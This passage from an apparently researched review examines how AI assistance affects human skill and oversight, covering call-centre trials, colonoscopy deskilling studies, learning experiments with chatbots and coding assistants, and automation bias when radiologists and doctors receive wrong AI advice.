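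A more serious problem for oversight is that the test measured only speed. The company's records didn't show whether workers had solved the problem in a particular chat, so a short chat during an outage could have contained a good answer or a hasty one. The tool had taught workers to finish chats faster, but it may not have taught them to recognise wrong answers.

The test was also too short to settle Bainbridge's worry about automation, which concerns people who go without practice for years. Workers in the study had usually been using the tool shortly before it failed, and few had used it for more than five months. The outage results also combine experienced workers with newcomers, who had little skill to lose. The next section discusses research on doctors who lose access to an AI tool, which provides more direct evidence about people who already knew their job.

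### Sounding more alike

The researchers also compared what workers wrote, using software that represents the meaning of a text as a list of numbers. They scored the similarity of two texts from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (same meaning). Before workers had the tool, a worker's chats from different months had an average similarity of 0.67. This is a useful benchmark because even one person writes differently when customers have different problems.

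Without the tool, chats by high-skilled and low-skilled workers had a similarity of 0.55, which did not change over time. Among workers with the tool, it rose to 0.61, halfway to the benchmark. Low-skilled workers changed their writing more, which suggests that they had come to write more like high-skilled workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive, since the topics of the chats could also have changed.

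One interpretation is that good practice had spread. The developer had trained the tool on top performers, and weaker workers solved more problems once they had it. Some of the change was probably better English, because the tool also made workers' writing clearer and more idiomatic, especially in the Philippines. Another interpretation is that the company was losing variety, because workers who might have approached a problem differently were now giving the same answer.

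One type of question from these chats shows why the similarity score can't distinguish between workers making fewer mistakes and workers all making the same one. Suppose a customer can't track employees' hours during business trips. If they have the premium version of the software, which includes this feature, something must be broken. If they have the standard version, which doesn't, they need to upgrade. The tool could make workers sound more alike by teaching them all to ask which version the customer has, which would reduce mistakes, or by teaching them all to assume it's the premium version, which would lead them to make the same mistake. The score would rise in both cases, but only the second would make workers less independent of the tool.

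Some of the similarity must also come from workers pasting in the same suggestions, which doesn't mean they had come to think alike. Researchers need cases with known answers to find out whether coached people make the same mistakes, and a later section describes experiments with such cases.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues worry about variety for another reason. The developer kept using top workers' chats to train the tool, and those workers were relying on it more and more. If they stop coming up with their own solutions, future versions will have fewer good new examples to learn from and may struggle with new problems. This resembles the circle of training and coaching described at the start, except that here the workers supply examples instead of ratings.

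The researchers found no sign of this decline during their study. Workers who started later, with a more recent version of the tool, gained about as much in their first month as those who started earlier. But a few months may be too short for such a decline to appear, especially when the company's products change slowly. The researchers suggest paying people for what they contribute to the training data, since a worker paid only for quick solutions has little reason to write a better reply than the one the AI suggests.

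### How support work differs from oversight

The jobs of working with AI suggestions and overseeing the AI may be converging. One manager told Brynjolfsson and colleagues that some call centres already have their most skilled workers review AI suggestions and write better ones. These workers are overseeing the AI, and may have spent months working with its suggestions themselves.

A support worker who rejects 62% of suggestions isn't necessarily better prepared for this than the Claude Code users who approve 97% of permission requests. The support worker can ignore a suggestion and keep typing, whereas someone who refuses a permission request stops the AI's work and may have to find another way to finish the task. Most of the rejected suggestions may also have been harmless but unnecessary, so the high rejection rate doesn't show that support workers reject the right ones.

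Support workers also learn from their customers, who usually tell them within minutes if a suggested fix doesn't work, so they can drop that advice next time. Many overseers lack this feedback, which seemed to matter in the experiments Berger and colleagues re-examined. The call-centre results therefore apply best to overseers who regularly learn how their decisions turned out.

Nobody deliberately gave these workers wrong suggestions, so the study can't show how many of the tool's mistakes they caught. It can show that they became faster and kept some of that speed without the tool.

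### What Alibaba's workers did with doubtful suggestions

A later study, *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026), comes a little closer to such a test. It reports a four-week trial that the online retailer Alibaba ran in early 2024 with 5,940 support workers, all with less than a year in the job. Alibaba randomly chose about half of them to receive an AI assistant. At the start of a chat, the assistant suggested what the customer's problem was and how to solve it. Workers could send the suggestion with one click, edit it first or ignore it.

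Workers with the assistant identified customers' problems about 8% faster and received slightly higher ratings. Customers were just as likely to come back within three days with the same problem, which happened after 38% of chats. Ni and colleagues point out that Alibaba's rules determined which solutions workers could offer, which limited how much better advice could help. Still, ratings rose without any sign that more problems had been solved, which is a reason not to judge help by how people feel about it.

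Workers used suggestions in 21.5% of chats, and in about four out of five of those they sent at least one unedited. Over the four weeks, they sent more and more suggestions unedited, while the number they edited stayed about the same. This could mean they had learned which suggestions to trust, or that they had stopped checking as closely.

To see how selective workers were, Ni and colleagues compared the assistant's diagnosis with the type of problem the worker recorded at the end of the chat. The table shows how often workers used a suggestion, for those with the lowest and highest customer ratings before the trial:

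| | Lowest-rated fifth | Highest-rated fifth |
|---|---|---|
| All chats | 39.3% | 18.3% |
| Diagnosis matched the recorded problem | 40.4% | 19.7% |
| Diagnosis didn't match | 37.0% | 15.5% |

The highest-rated and lowest-rated workers both used suggestions almost as often when the diagnosis didn't match as when it did. Ni and colleagues stress that the drop was similar in the two groups, at about three to four percentage points. In relative terms, however, the highest-rated workers cut their use by about 21% and the lowest-rated by about 8%. The highest-rated workers may therefore have been somewhat more discerning, though neither group was very discerning.

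A mismatch can occur without an AI error, because the worker may have recorded the wrong problem or the customer may have raised a second one later. Some of the errors an overseer most needs to catch will also be missing from the last row, because a worker who believed a wrong diagnosis would probably record it as the problem, so the two would match.

The assistant also changed what customers did. When workers used its suggestions, customers sent more short replies such as "yes", wrote shorter messages and uploaded fewer pictures. Ni and colleagues think customers were giving less detail about their problem and more often just confirming what the worker said. This saves time when the diagnosis is right, but leaves the worker with less evidence that could reveal a mistake when it is wrong.

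As in the earlier study, the best workers seemed to do worse with the assistant. Average ratings rose by 0.81 points out of five for the lowest-rated fifth of workers and fell by 0.28 for the highest-rated fifth, whose customers also came back slightly more often with the same problem. After using the assistant, these top workers spent more time in other chats and replied more slowly. Ni and colleagues think the interruptions hurt service, and they found little evidence that the workers were trusting bad suggestions.

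The changes in ratings are probably exaggerated. The researchers grouped workers by their ratings in the four weeks before the trial, and people who have had an unusually bad month tend to do better the next month without any help. Comparing them with similar workers who lacked the assistant should remove this effect. But the estimated gain for the lowest-rated fifth is almost identical to the raw rise in their ratings, 0.80 points, which implies that almost none of the rise was a natural rebound. The size of the gain is also hard to believe for a tool that only helps with the start of a chat. The estimates imply that using the assistant in every chat would raise these workers' average rating from 2.2 to about 4.3, higher than the top group's 4.0 before the trial.

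Alibaba gave the assistant to all its support workers the day after the trial ended. Ni and colleagues leave long-term learning and deskilling to future research.

### Coaching between calls

*How AI-Augmented Training Improves Worker Productivity* (Fouarge, Fregin and colleagues, 2025) studies a European financial company that used AI to train its telephone staff. The AI analysed recordings of past calls, and human trainers decided what to tell each worker. The workers had no direct access to the results and took their calls without live suggestions or other AI help, so any improvement was in their unaided performance.

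All but the most experienced workers already had one-to-one training about every two weeks. Trainers used to prepare by choosing three of the worker's calls, which often gave a misleading picture. The new system labelled the topics and the worker's way of speaking in every call, using categories the company had set in advance, and measured how long customers spent on hold. A trainer could see, for example, that a worker struggled with calls about unemployment, and then help them with that topic.

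The company introduced the system to two teams in May 2023 and two more in July, while a fifth team did not get it until November. The study covered 147 workers and almost 188,000 calls. Calls became about 60 seconds (9%) shorter, close to the 8.5% drop that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found with live suggestions. Workers with less than four months in the job saved 131 seconds per call, mainly by talking less and putting customers on hold less. More experienced workers saved 41 seconds and used fewer filler words. Customer satisfaction rose slightly, but customers rated only about 7% of calls and the rise could be due to chance.

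Fouarge and colleagues argue that people who don't use AI during their work are less likely to follow its instructions blindly. Keeping AI out of the work itself would suit overseers. An AI could look for patterns in their past verdicts, and a trainer could discuss these with them, without anyone showing them the AI's opinion on the next case. They would still learn to look for whatever the AI can detect, so the trainer would need another way to find mistakes that both the overseer and the AI missed.

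The evidence is weaker than the number of calls suggests. There were only five teams, each with its own trainer, but the analysis treats the workers as independent of each other. If one trainer got better that summer, the whole team would improve together, and that would look like an effect of the system. The fifth team also included many experienced workers, though the results were similar when the researchers compared the May teams only with the July teams. The main measure was again speed. The company didn't track how often workers solved customers' problems, because it says they eventually solve nearly all of them, alone or with help.

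A registered trial, *AI Tool Use, Take-Up, and Learning*, may provide better evidence. A large technology company randomly gave some of its sales and support staff a set of AI tools, including assistants that listen to live calls, and the researchers plan to study "subsequent learning" among other outcomes. Companies that run such trials could also switch the assistant off for randomly chosen staff on randomly chosen days and check the quality of their answers. This would avoid the outage test's two main weaknesses, because the timing would be random and the company would measure more than speed.

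## Whether skills survive when the AI is taken away

Four clinics in Poland came close to running such a trial with doctors. From late 2021, they examined some patients with an AI tool and others without it, based on randomly chosen dates. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared the doctors' unaided work before the tool arrived with their unaided work afterwards.

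The doctors were performing colonoscopies, in which they guide a camera through the large bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The AI marks suspicious spots on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers.

Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In roughly the three months before the clinics introduced the tool, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations, or 28.4%. In the three months after, on days without AI, they found them in 145 of 648, or 22.4%. Chance alone would be unlikely to produce a fall of six percentage points, though the true fall could be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 points.

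Because the dates were chosen at random, days with and without AI in the same winter can be compared fairly. But only the comparison between autumn and winter could reveal deskilling, and the random choice of dates doesn't help with that.

### What else changed that winter

A detection rate depends on how many patients have adenomas as well as on how well doctors find them. In these records, doctors found adenomas in 36% of patients aged 60 or over and 15% of younger ones. The winter patients were slightly younger, which would lower the rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for both and still found a fall in the detection rate. But they could adjust only for what the clinics had recorded, and the reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of patients.

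A larger change came on 1 January 2022, when Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme and the clinics used the free capacity to see more people from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 before the tool was introduced to 1,382 afterwards, including those done with AI. The extra patients may have differed from the autumn ones in ways that age and sex don't capture. The researchers had no data on how long doctors spent looking, so they couldn't check whether examinations had become more hurried. Clinics without AI during the same months would have made a useful comparison, since the season and the suspension would have affected them too.

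On days with AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, no better than before they had the tool. An earlier randomised trial found that the same tool raised detection by about a fifth. If it did so here, doctors with intact skills would have found adenomas in about 21% of the winter patients without it, close to the 22.4% they did find. The winter patients may therefore just have had fewer adenomas, though this evidence is ambiguous.

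But the figures would look the same if the doctors had started searching less carefully and the AI only partly made up for it. Budzyń and colleagues favour this explanation. They add that randomised trials may have exaggerated AI's benefit, because doctors in those trials also switched between working with and without it, and may have done worse than usual without it.

Rates fell most at the two clinics where they had been highest in the autumn. These clinics may have had the most skill to lose, or they may just have had an unusually good autumn. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, didn't change, but there were too few to conclude much from this. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, classes evidence from before-and-after studies like this one as a "signal", which can suggest a hypothesis but not confirm it.

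### Doctors who stopped using the AI

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, planned their study in advance. Thirteen doctors at three Norwegian clinics worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They performed 5,013 colonoscopies between November 2021 and June 2025. The researchers counted the examinations in which a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. (Polyps include adenomas and other growths, and the doctors estimated the size themselves.)

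| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced (100–1,000 earlier colonoscopies) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced (over 1,000) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The tool helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After it was taken away, neither group's results clearly differed from their starting level. The less experienced doctors' apparent gain, from 31.9% to 36.3%, almost disappeared when the researchers adjusted for which doctor did each examination. The average had risen because the three doctors with the highest starting rates did most of the group's examinations in the last phase.

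The experienced doctors' results are compatible with anything between a fall to about 23% and a rise to about 31%, so a lasting loss as large as the Polish one is unlikely, but a smaller one is possible. The results for the less experienced doctors are harder to interpret. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, and the about 17 months of practice the group had gained since the first phase could have hidden a loss. The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI.

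The experienced doctors also found no more polyps with the AI than without it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some may have disliked the tool and not used it effectively. Doctors who pay little attention to a tool are unlikely to lose skill because of it.

Pedersen and colleagues offer another explanation for why the two studies differ. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. The Polish doctors' decline may therefore have been a lapse that would have faded once they stopped using the tool. Nobody has tested this explanation, and the two teams weren't entirely separate, because Yuichi Mori worked on both studies. If the explanation is right, the Polish doctors had lost attention more than ability. Overseers would still have a problem, because they usually work with the AI every day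 and would never get the break they needed to recover.

Pedersen and colleagues also found no decline. Over three years, doctors' detection rates without AI held steady, and those of the best doctors rose. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, calls this a "reassuring signal". But three years is long enough for doctors to improve for other reasons.

### Doctors who trained with AI

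Trainees have no established skill to lose, but they could fail to gain one, a problem that The Next Web's *Never-skilling* calls "never-skilling". In colonoscopy, the limited evidence suggests that this does not happen.

*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared six doctors at one Polish centre. Three had trained with AI and three without it, each completing at least 500 supervised examinations. In the first 1,000 examinations that each doctor performed without AI after training, those who had trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, compared with 30.3% for the others. They also found more sessile lesions, which lie flat against the bowel wall (12.5% compared with 7.1%).

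Orzeszko and colleagues think the tool's false alarms may have helped, because a trainee who keeps having to check marked spots gets into the habit of looking closely. The doctors who had trained with AI did seem to take about a minute longer over each examination, though the timings were missing for 38% of patients.

This comparison covers six thousand examinations but only six doctors, so it is less precise than the number of examinations suggests. The doctors weren't randomly assigned to train with the AI, and they may have learned from different mentors. The study therefore can't rule out that the three who trained with the AI were simply better doctors. Even if the AI had no effect, those three would be the best three of the six one time in twenty by chance.

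### Experiments that randomised people

None of these studies randomly assigned doctors to work with or without AI. Experiments with chatbots have used random assignment, but over much shorter periods and mostly with people who were not professionals.

*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) describes a study at a high school in Turkey. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, nearly 1,000 students took part in four 90-minute mathematics sessions in autumn 2023. One group practised with textbooks and notes, another with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, and a third with a version that used teachers' input to give hints instead of answers. Students then took a test without AI.

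KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that students with the ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than those without AI, but scored 17% lower on the test. Students with a hint-giving version solved 127% more practice problems, but scored about the same on the test as students who had practised alone. A company that trains overseers with an AI coach could similarly overestimate how much they have learned if it judged their progress by how well they do with the coach on.

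Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found an effect after much less help. They recruited 1,222 people online for three experiments of about 15 minutes each. People practised on 11 or 12 fraction problems in the first two experiments and on five reading questions in the third. Some had a GPT-5 assistant, which already had the answers in the fraction experiments. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems to do alone. Participants could skip a problem, and their pay didn't depend on their answers.

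| Test without AI | Solved, after AI help | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after AI help | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 73% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first row probably overstates the effect. The researchers dropped people who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but people with the assistant could pass by copying its answers. These rules removed 41 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it, so the comparison group lost many of its weakest members. The second experiment used a short test beforehand to decide whom to drop. The gap in problems solved shrank from 16 points to 6, and the difference in skipping could be due to chance.

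Part of the gap is missed practice. The people without the assistant had just worked through the practice problems and seen the right answer after each mistake, while many of those with it had asked for the answers. Liu and colleagues think effort also matters, because working alone feels harder to someone who has just had answers in seconds. Forgetting doesn't explain the gap, because people don't forget fractions in ten minutes.

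In the second fraction experiment, people who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the test problems, and those who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76%. People who had the assistant but didn't use it solved 89%, compared with 77% for those who never had it. Both of these last two groups had practised alone, so the people who ignored the assistant were probably already more able or motivated. The same could be true, to a lesser extent, of those who asked for hints.

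### Learning to find errors in code

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports the experiment that comes closest to oversight. Fifty-two software developers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library none had used before. Half had a GPT-4o assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

According to Anthropic, where Tamkin works, developers with the assistant scored 50% on average and those without it scored 67%. In the paper, the gap is 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The developers with the assistant finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance.

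The gap was widest on questions about debugging, which means finding out why code fails. This is a large part of overseeing an AI that writes code. Developers without the assistant had run into more errors and fixed them alone, and Shen and Tamkin think this is how they learned. They also watched screen recordings to see how people had used the assistant:

| How people used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average minutes |
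|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Began with questions, then left the coding to it | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Repeatedly had it check or fix their code | 4 | 24% | 31 |

These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, but the last row is still worrying for oversight. The four people in it took the longest and scored the lowest. They spent much of their time on errors, as an overseer does, but left the diagnosis to the assistant.

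Shen and Tamkin also had trouble keeping participants from using AI. In two early pilots on a different recruitment platform, about 35% and then 25% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. They solved this by changing platforms and checking screen recordings. Liu and colleagues also recruited people online and asked them not to use AI on the test, so some scores recorded as unaided may have come from people who used it.

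### What could reconcile the results

Experience alone doesn't explain who loses skill. Among experienced doctors, detection fell in Poland but did not clearly fall in Norway. Beginners learned less with AI in the coding and mathematics experiments, but trainee doctors seemed to learn more with it. Call-centre workers kept their speed when their tool failed.

The results fit better with a difference in what people had to do while the AI was on. A chatbot can finish a whole task and leave the person with nothing to practise. The colonoscopy tool only marks a spot, and the doctor still has to steer the camera, look and decide whether the spot is a polyp. The marks may give a trainee extra practice, but they may replace some of the searching that an experienced doctor already does well. The two Polish studies used the same product, Olympus's ENDO-AID, so a difference between tools can't explain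 why one found a loss and the other a gain.

Other research also points to effort. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles, people asked for AI help more often when it cost them less, and those who asked for it did worse once it was gone. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning* describes a study of chess training in which students could ask for AI help whenever they wanted. They knew too much help would hurt their learning, but still asked for it when a position was difficult. The harm to their learning was still present weeks after the training ended.

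In most of these studies, people chose how hard to try, so keen learners may account for some of the pattern. The school experiment is stronger evidence because the researchers decided who got hints and who got answers.

Experts may also seem less prone to losing skills through AI use than they are. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming contests, from 2018 to 2025. Among ordinary users, those whose practice records showed more signs of AI use improved more slowly. There was no such link among competitors on the rosters of two elite contests. The paper suggests that these contests, which don't allow AI, select people who use AI to support their practice instead of replacing it. People whose skills suffered would not have qualified. A company that tested only its most senior overseers could be misled in the same way.

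The studies also measured different things. The call-centre outage test measured speed, while most of the others measured whether people found or solved something. In the coding experiment, people with the assistant were about as fast as those without it but understood less, so a test of speed alone would not have detected the harm.

The experiments are also too short to show what years of AI use would do. For longer-term evidence, *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) cites a 2018 study of accountants who had relied on automated software, though not AI, for more than a decade. They had forgotten how to do several routine tasks without it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why such evidence is rare for AI. Controlled experiments can measure learning, but only on a small scale, and companies' usage records cover many people but don't show what they have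 learned.

### Whether lost skills matter

Some lost skills may no longer be needed. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), the surgeon Nabil Chehade says he once worried that younger surgeons trained in keyhole and robotic surgery wouldn't know how to open a patient's abdomen if something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he says, surgeons could deal with many of those complications without opening the abdomen.

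In a letter about the Polish colonoscopy study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call this kind of change "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably does part of a job, people practise that part less and turn their attention elsewhere. A doctor might spend less effort scanning for polyps and more on making sure the camera sees every fold of the bowel. Van de Sande and colleagues compare this to the effects of calculators and autopilot, and say the Polish study shows that it is already happening. Budzyń and colleagues replied more cautiously that their study was meant to generate hypotheses.

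Even van de Sande and colleagues say reallocation becomes unsafe if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities people need when the AI is absent, working badly or misleading. Most of an overseer's job depends on those abilities. People rarely check a calculator's sums because it almost never gets them wrong, but companies employ overseers because AI systems do make mistakes. Chehade's example also differs from oversight, because surgeons usually know when an operation has gone wrong and the new tools helped them put it right, while an overseer first has to notice that there is a problem.

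A hypothetical example shows how far the objection holds. Suppose there are 100 adenomas. The AI marks 80, and a doctor finds all of those plus 60% of the other 20, for a total of 92. If the doctor's unaided detection rate falls from 60% to 45%, the total drops to 89. That is a loss of three adenomas, compared with 15 if the AI were switched off, and a hospital with a reliable tool might accept it. But the doctor now finds only 9 of the 20 adenomas that the AI missed, instead of 12, and finding those is the part of the job that corresponds to oversight. The real loss could be larger or smaller, because a detection rate doesn't show whether the adenomas a doctor no longer finds are the ones the AI misses.

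Overseers don't need to keep every skill. Shen and Tamkin expect that remembering exact syntax will matter less as AI writes more code, while reading code, debugging and understanding the underlying concepts will still matter for checking it. But people may learn these skills by practising ones they no longer need. Liu and colleagues make the same point about fractions, which a calculator can handle but students have to master before they can learn algebra. In the coding experiment, developers seem to have learned to debug by writing code that didn't work, so overseers who stop writing code may need another way to practise finding errors.

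## Whether clinicians notice when the AI's advice is wrong

Doctors who have kept all their skill can still fail to use it when an AI shows them a wrong answer. Medicine is a good field for testing this because researchers can plant mistakes in the AI's advice on old cases with known answers and see who catches them, without putting patients at risk.

### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. Each mammogram had a suggested rating that appeared to come from an AI. The suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the AI, and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

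| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

In RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, Dratsch calls it surprising that the suggestions affected even the very experienced radiologists, who averaged more than 15 years in the job. The reported figures imply that the inexperienced group was right on about 62% of the 40 mammograms and the very experienced group on about 71%. Someone who accepted every suggestion would have been right on 70%.

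The researchers simulated the AI, choosing its suggestions and displaying them in a convincing interface with heat maps. Sánchez notes that its 30% error rate was far higher than that of systems in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the ratings. The experiment therefore shows that wrong advice can sway radiologists, but not how often it does so in a clinic. The high error rate could even have weakened the effect, if seeing many odd suggestions made these radiologists more suspicious than colleagues whose AI rarely errs.

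Dratsch and colleagues also compared wrong advice only with right advice, so the radiologists might have misjudged some of the 12 mammograms even without advice. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tested readers both with and without AI. Ten readers from Britain's NHS Breast Screening Programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without AI. Six weeks later they read the same cases with Lunit, a commercial AI that marks suspicious areas. The researchers had picked the cases so that the AI missed a cancer in 14 and raised a false alarm in another 14.

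The readers' median detection rate for cancers the AI missed fell from 71% alone to 39% with the AI. This is over-reliance in the strict sense, and it resembles the behavior of the invented overseer at the start, who relaxed whenever the assistant flagged nothing. But readers did better with the AI on its false alarms, correctly clearing 39% of the healthy women instead of 21%. Both changes could be partly due to readers sending fewer women for further tests in the second round.

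Cameras tracked the readers' eyes. On the missed cancers, readers fixated 0.44 times a second with the AI and 0.47 times without it, which seems too small a difference to explain the whole fall in detection. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the researchers advise developers to focus on reducing missed cancers, since people may dismiss false alarms. But they warn against adding more marks, because readers spent 34 seconds on cases with four or more marks and 25 seconds on cases with none.

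People also follow bad advice from other people. Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, labeled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy about as much under either label.

### How much experience protects

Experience protected clinicians much more strongly in two smaller studies. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026), 20 radiology residents read descriptions of 15 fictitious breast cases, each with an AI's estimate of the risk of cancer. For each case, some residents saw a sensible estimate and others saw one that differed from it by 33 to 80 percentage points.

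Residents early in their training chose the right next step in 77.3% of cases with a sensible estimate and 45.3% with a misleading one. Advanced residents, who had all completed a rotation in breast imaging, did almost equally well with both, at 90.7% and 89.3%. They also recognised the misleading estimates, for which their median confidence in the AI's estimate fell from 5 to 1 on a 5-point scale, while that of the early-stage residents fell only from 4 to 3. But residents had to give this confidence rating in every case, which probably encouraged them to question the estimate.

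In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on brain scans. When the AI reported false findings, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable fell from 63% to 23%. The share for very experienced readers stayed at 63%. Each figure comes from only 30 readings.

In both studies, the doctor could compare the AI's claim with a written description or a marked spot. The NHS readers had to search the whole image for cancers that the AI had left unmarked. This could explain why their long experience protected them so little, though experienced readers in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues also struggled when the AI made a specific suggestion.

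### An AI that stops working

Noticing one bad suggestion is different from noticing that a system has broken down. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested whether people notice a breakdown in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. The 48 participants were 18 final-year medical students, 19 resident physicians and 11 experienced doctors. Few specialised in cardiology.

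Participants classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with pictures of each sound on the screen. They had read that the AI was 96% accurate. But the researchers had edited its advice so that it was right for nine of the first ten sounds, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten.

Half of the participants saw the AI's advice before they heard the sound. The other half had to give their own answer and rate their confidence before they saw the advice. They could then listen again and change their answer. This is a form of cognitive forcing. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane recommends the same habit to trainees as the easiest protection against anchoring on someone else's answer.

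Average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block of ten sounds to 58% in the last, although the researchers had chosen sounds of similar difficulty for each block. The answers people gave before seeing the advice stayed about equally accurate throughout, so people working alone would have done better in the last three blocks than people with the AI did.

Schlicker and colleagues propose two standards for successful oversight. People working with the AI should do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than people alone. Participants missed the first standard while the AI was working well, scoring 81% to the AI's 90%. Once the AI deteriorated, they did better than it did but worse than people alone.

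After the experiment, only six of the 48 participants (12.5%) said without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 (37.5%) said this.

They had evidence that something was wrong. Someone who identifies 75% of the sounds correctly, with errors unrelated to the AI's, would disagree with the AI on about 30% of sounds if it were 90% accurate, and on about 75% if it were always wrong. But a disagreement doesn't show who is mistaken, and someone who believes the AI is 96% accurate may decide that they misheard.

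Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the advertised 96% led people to question their own judgement before they questioned the AI. Among those who answered first, confidence in their initial answers had clearly fallen by the third block, although the answers were no less accurate. Trust in the AI didn't clearly fall until the fourth.

They call this interpretation tentative, and the evidence for it is thin. Participants rated their confidence after every sound but their trust only twice in each block, so a fall in trust would take longer to detect. Over the whole experiment, trust and post-advice confidence fell by almost the same amount, both from about 3.4 to 3.0 on scales of 1 to 5.

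### Why answering first didn't help

Overall, people who answered before seeing the advice were about as accurate as those who saw the advice first. In the last block, where all the advice was wrong, they were less accurate (52% compared with 65%). Because there were only two possible answers, these percentages are also the rates at which people rejected the advice.

The evidence that answering first didn't help is stronger than the evidence that it did harm. The two groups' results diverged across the four blocks by more than chance would easily explain. But with 24 people in each group and large differences between individuals, the gap in the last block alone could be due to chance.

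That block is also harder to interpret because Schlicker and colleagues paired each sound with the picture of a different recording, which they intended as an extra sign that the system was malfunctioning. They acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the mismatch from that of the wrong advice.

The people who answered first already had the mismatched sound and picture when they gave their initial answers, and those answers were not clearly less accurate than the ones in earlier blocks. So the mismatch didn't make them bad at judging the sounds, and it can't by itself explain why they then gave up correct answers. It may still have made them less sure of themselves, and so easier for the AI to sway.

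The experiment has other limits. Everyone went through the blocks in the same order, so tiredness could have made them more willing to accept advice in later blocks. Real malfunctions may be subtler or come and go, and doctors in a clinic have other information about the patient. Experience made no clear difference to the results, but nearly half of the participants had no professional experience. A later section discusses other tests of cognitive forcing, which used different tasks and procedures.

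### Wrong advice from language models

Language models can give reasons and sources for a wrong diagnosis, which might make it more persuasive. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o along with their usual sources. For a randomly chosen half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

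Doctors who received error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received some flawed ones scored 73.3%. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases respectively. These averages include the three cases where both groups received good advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the second group's reasoning scores averaged only about 62% on the cases with flawed advice.

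NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. The rest couldn't have followed its advice, so the effect on those who did consult it may have been larger than the averages suggest. The doctors were clearly still susceptible to bad advice after training. Sánchez points out that every participant had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether untrained doctors would have done worse. It also had no group without AI, so it doesn't establish that bad advice made doctors do worse than they would have alone.

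Clinicians can also fail to benefit from good advice. Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 physicians worked through complex cases with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial didn't establish why the doctors gained so little from it.

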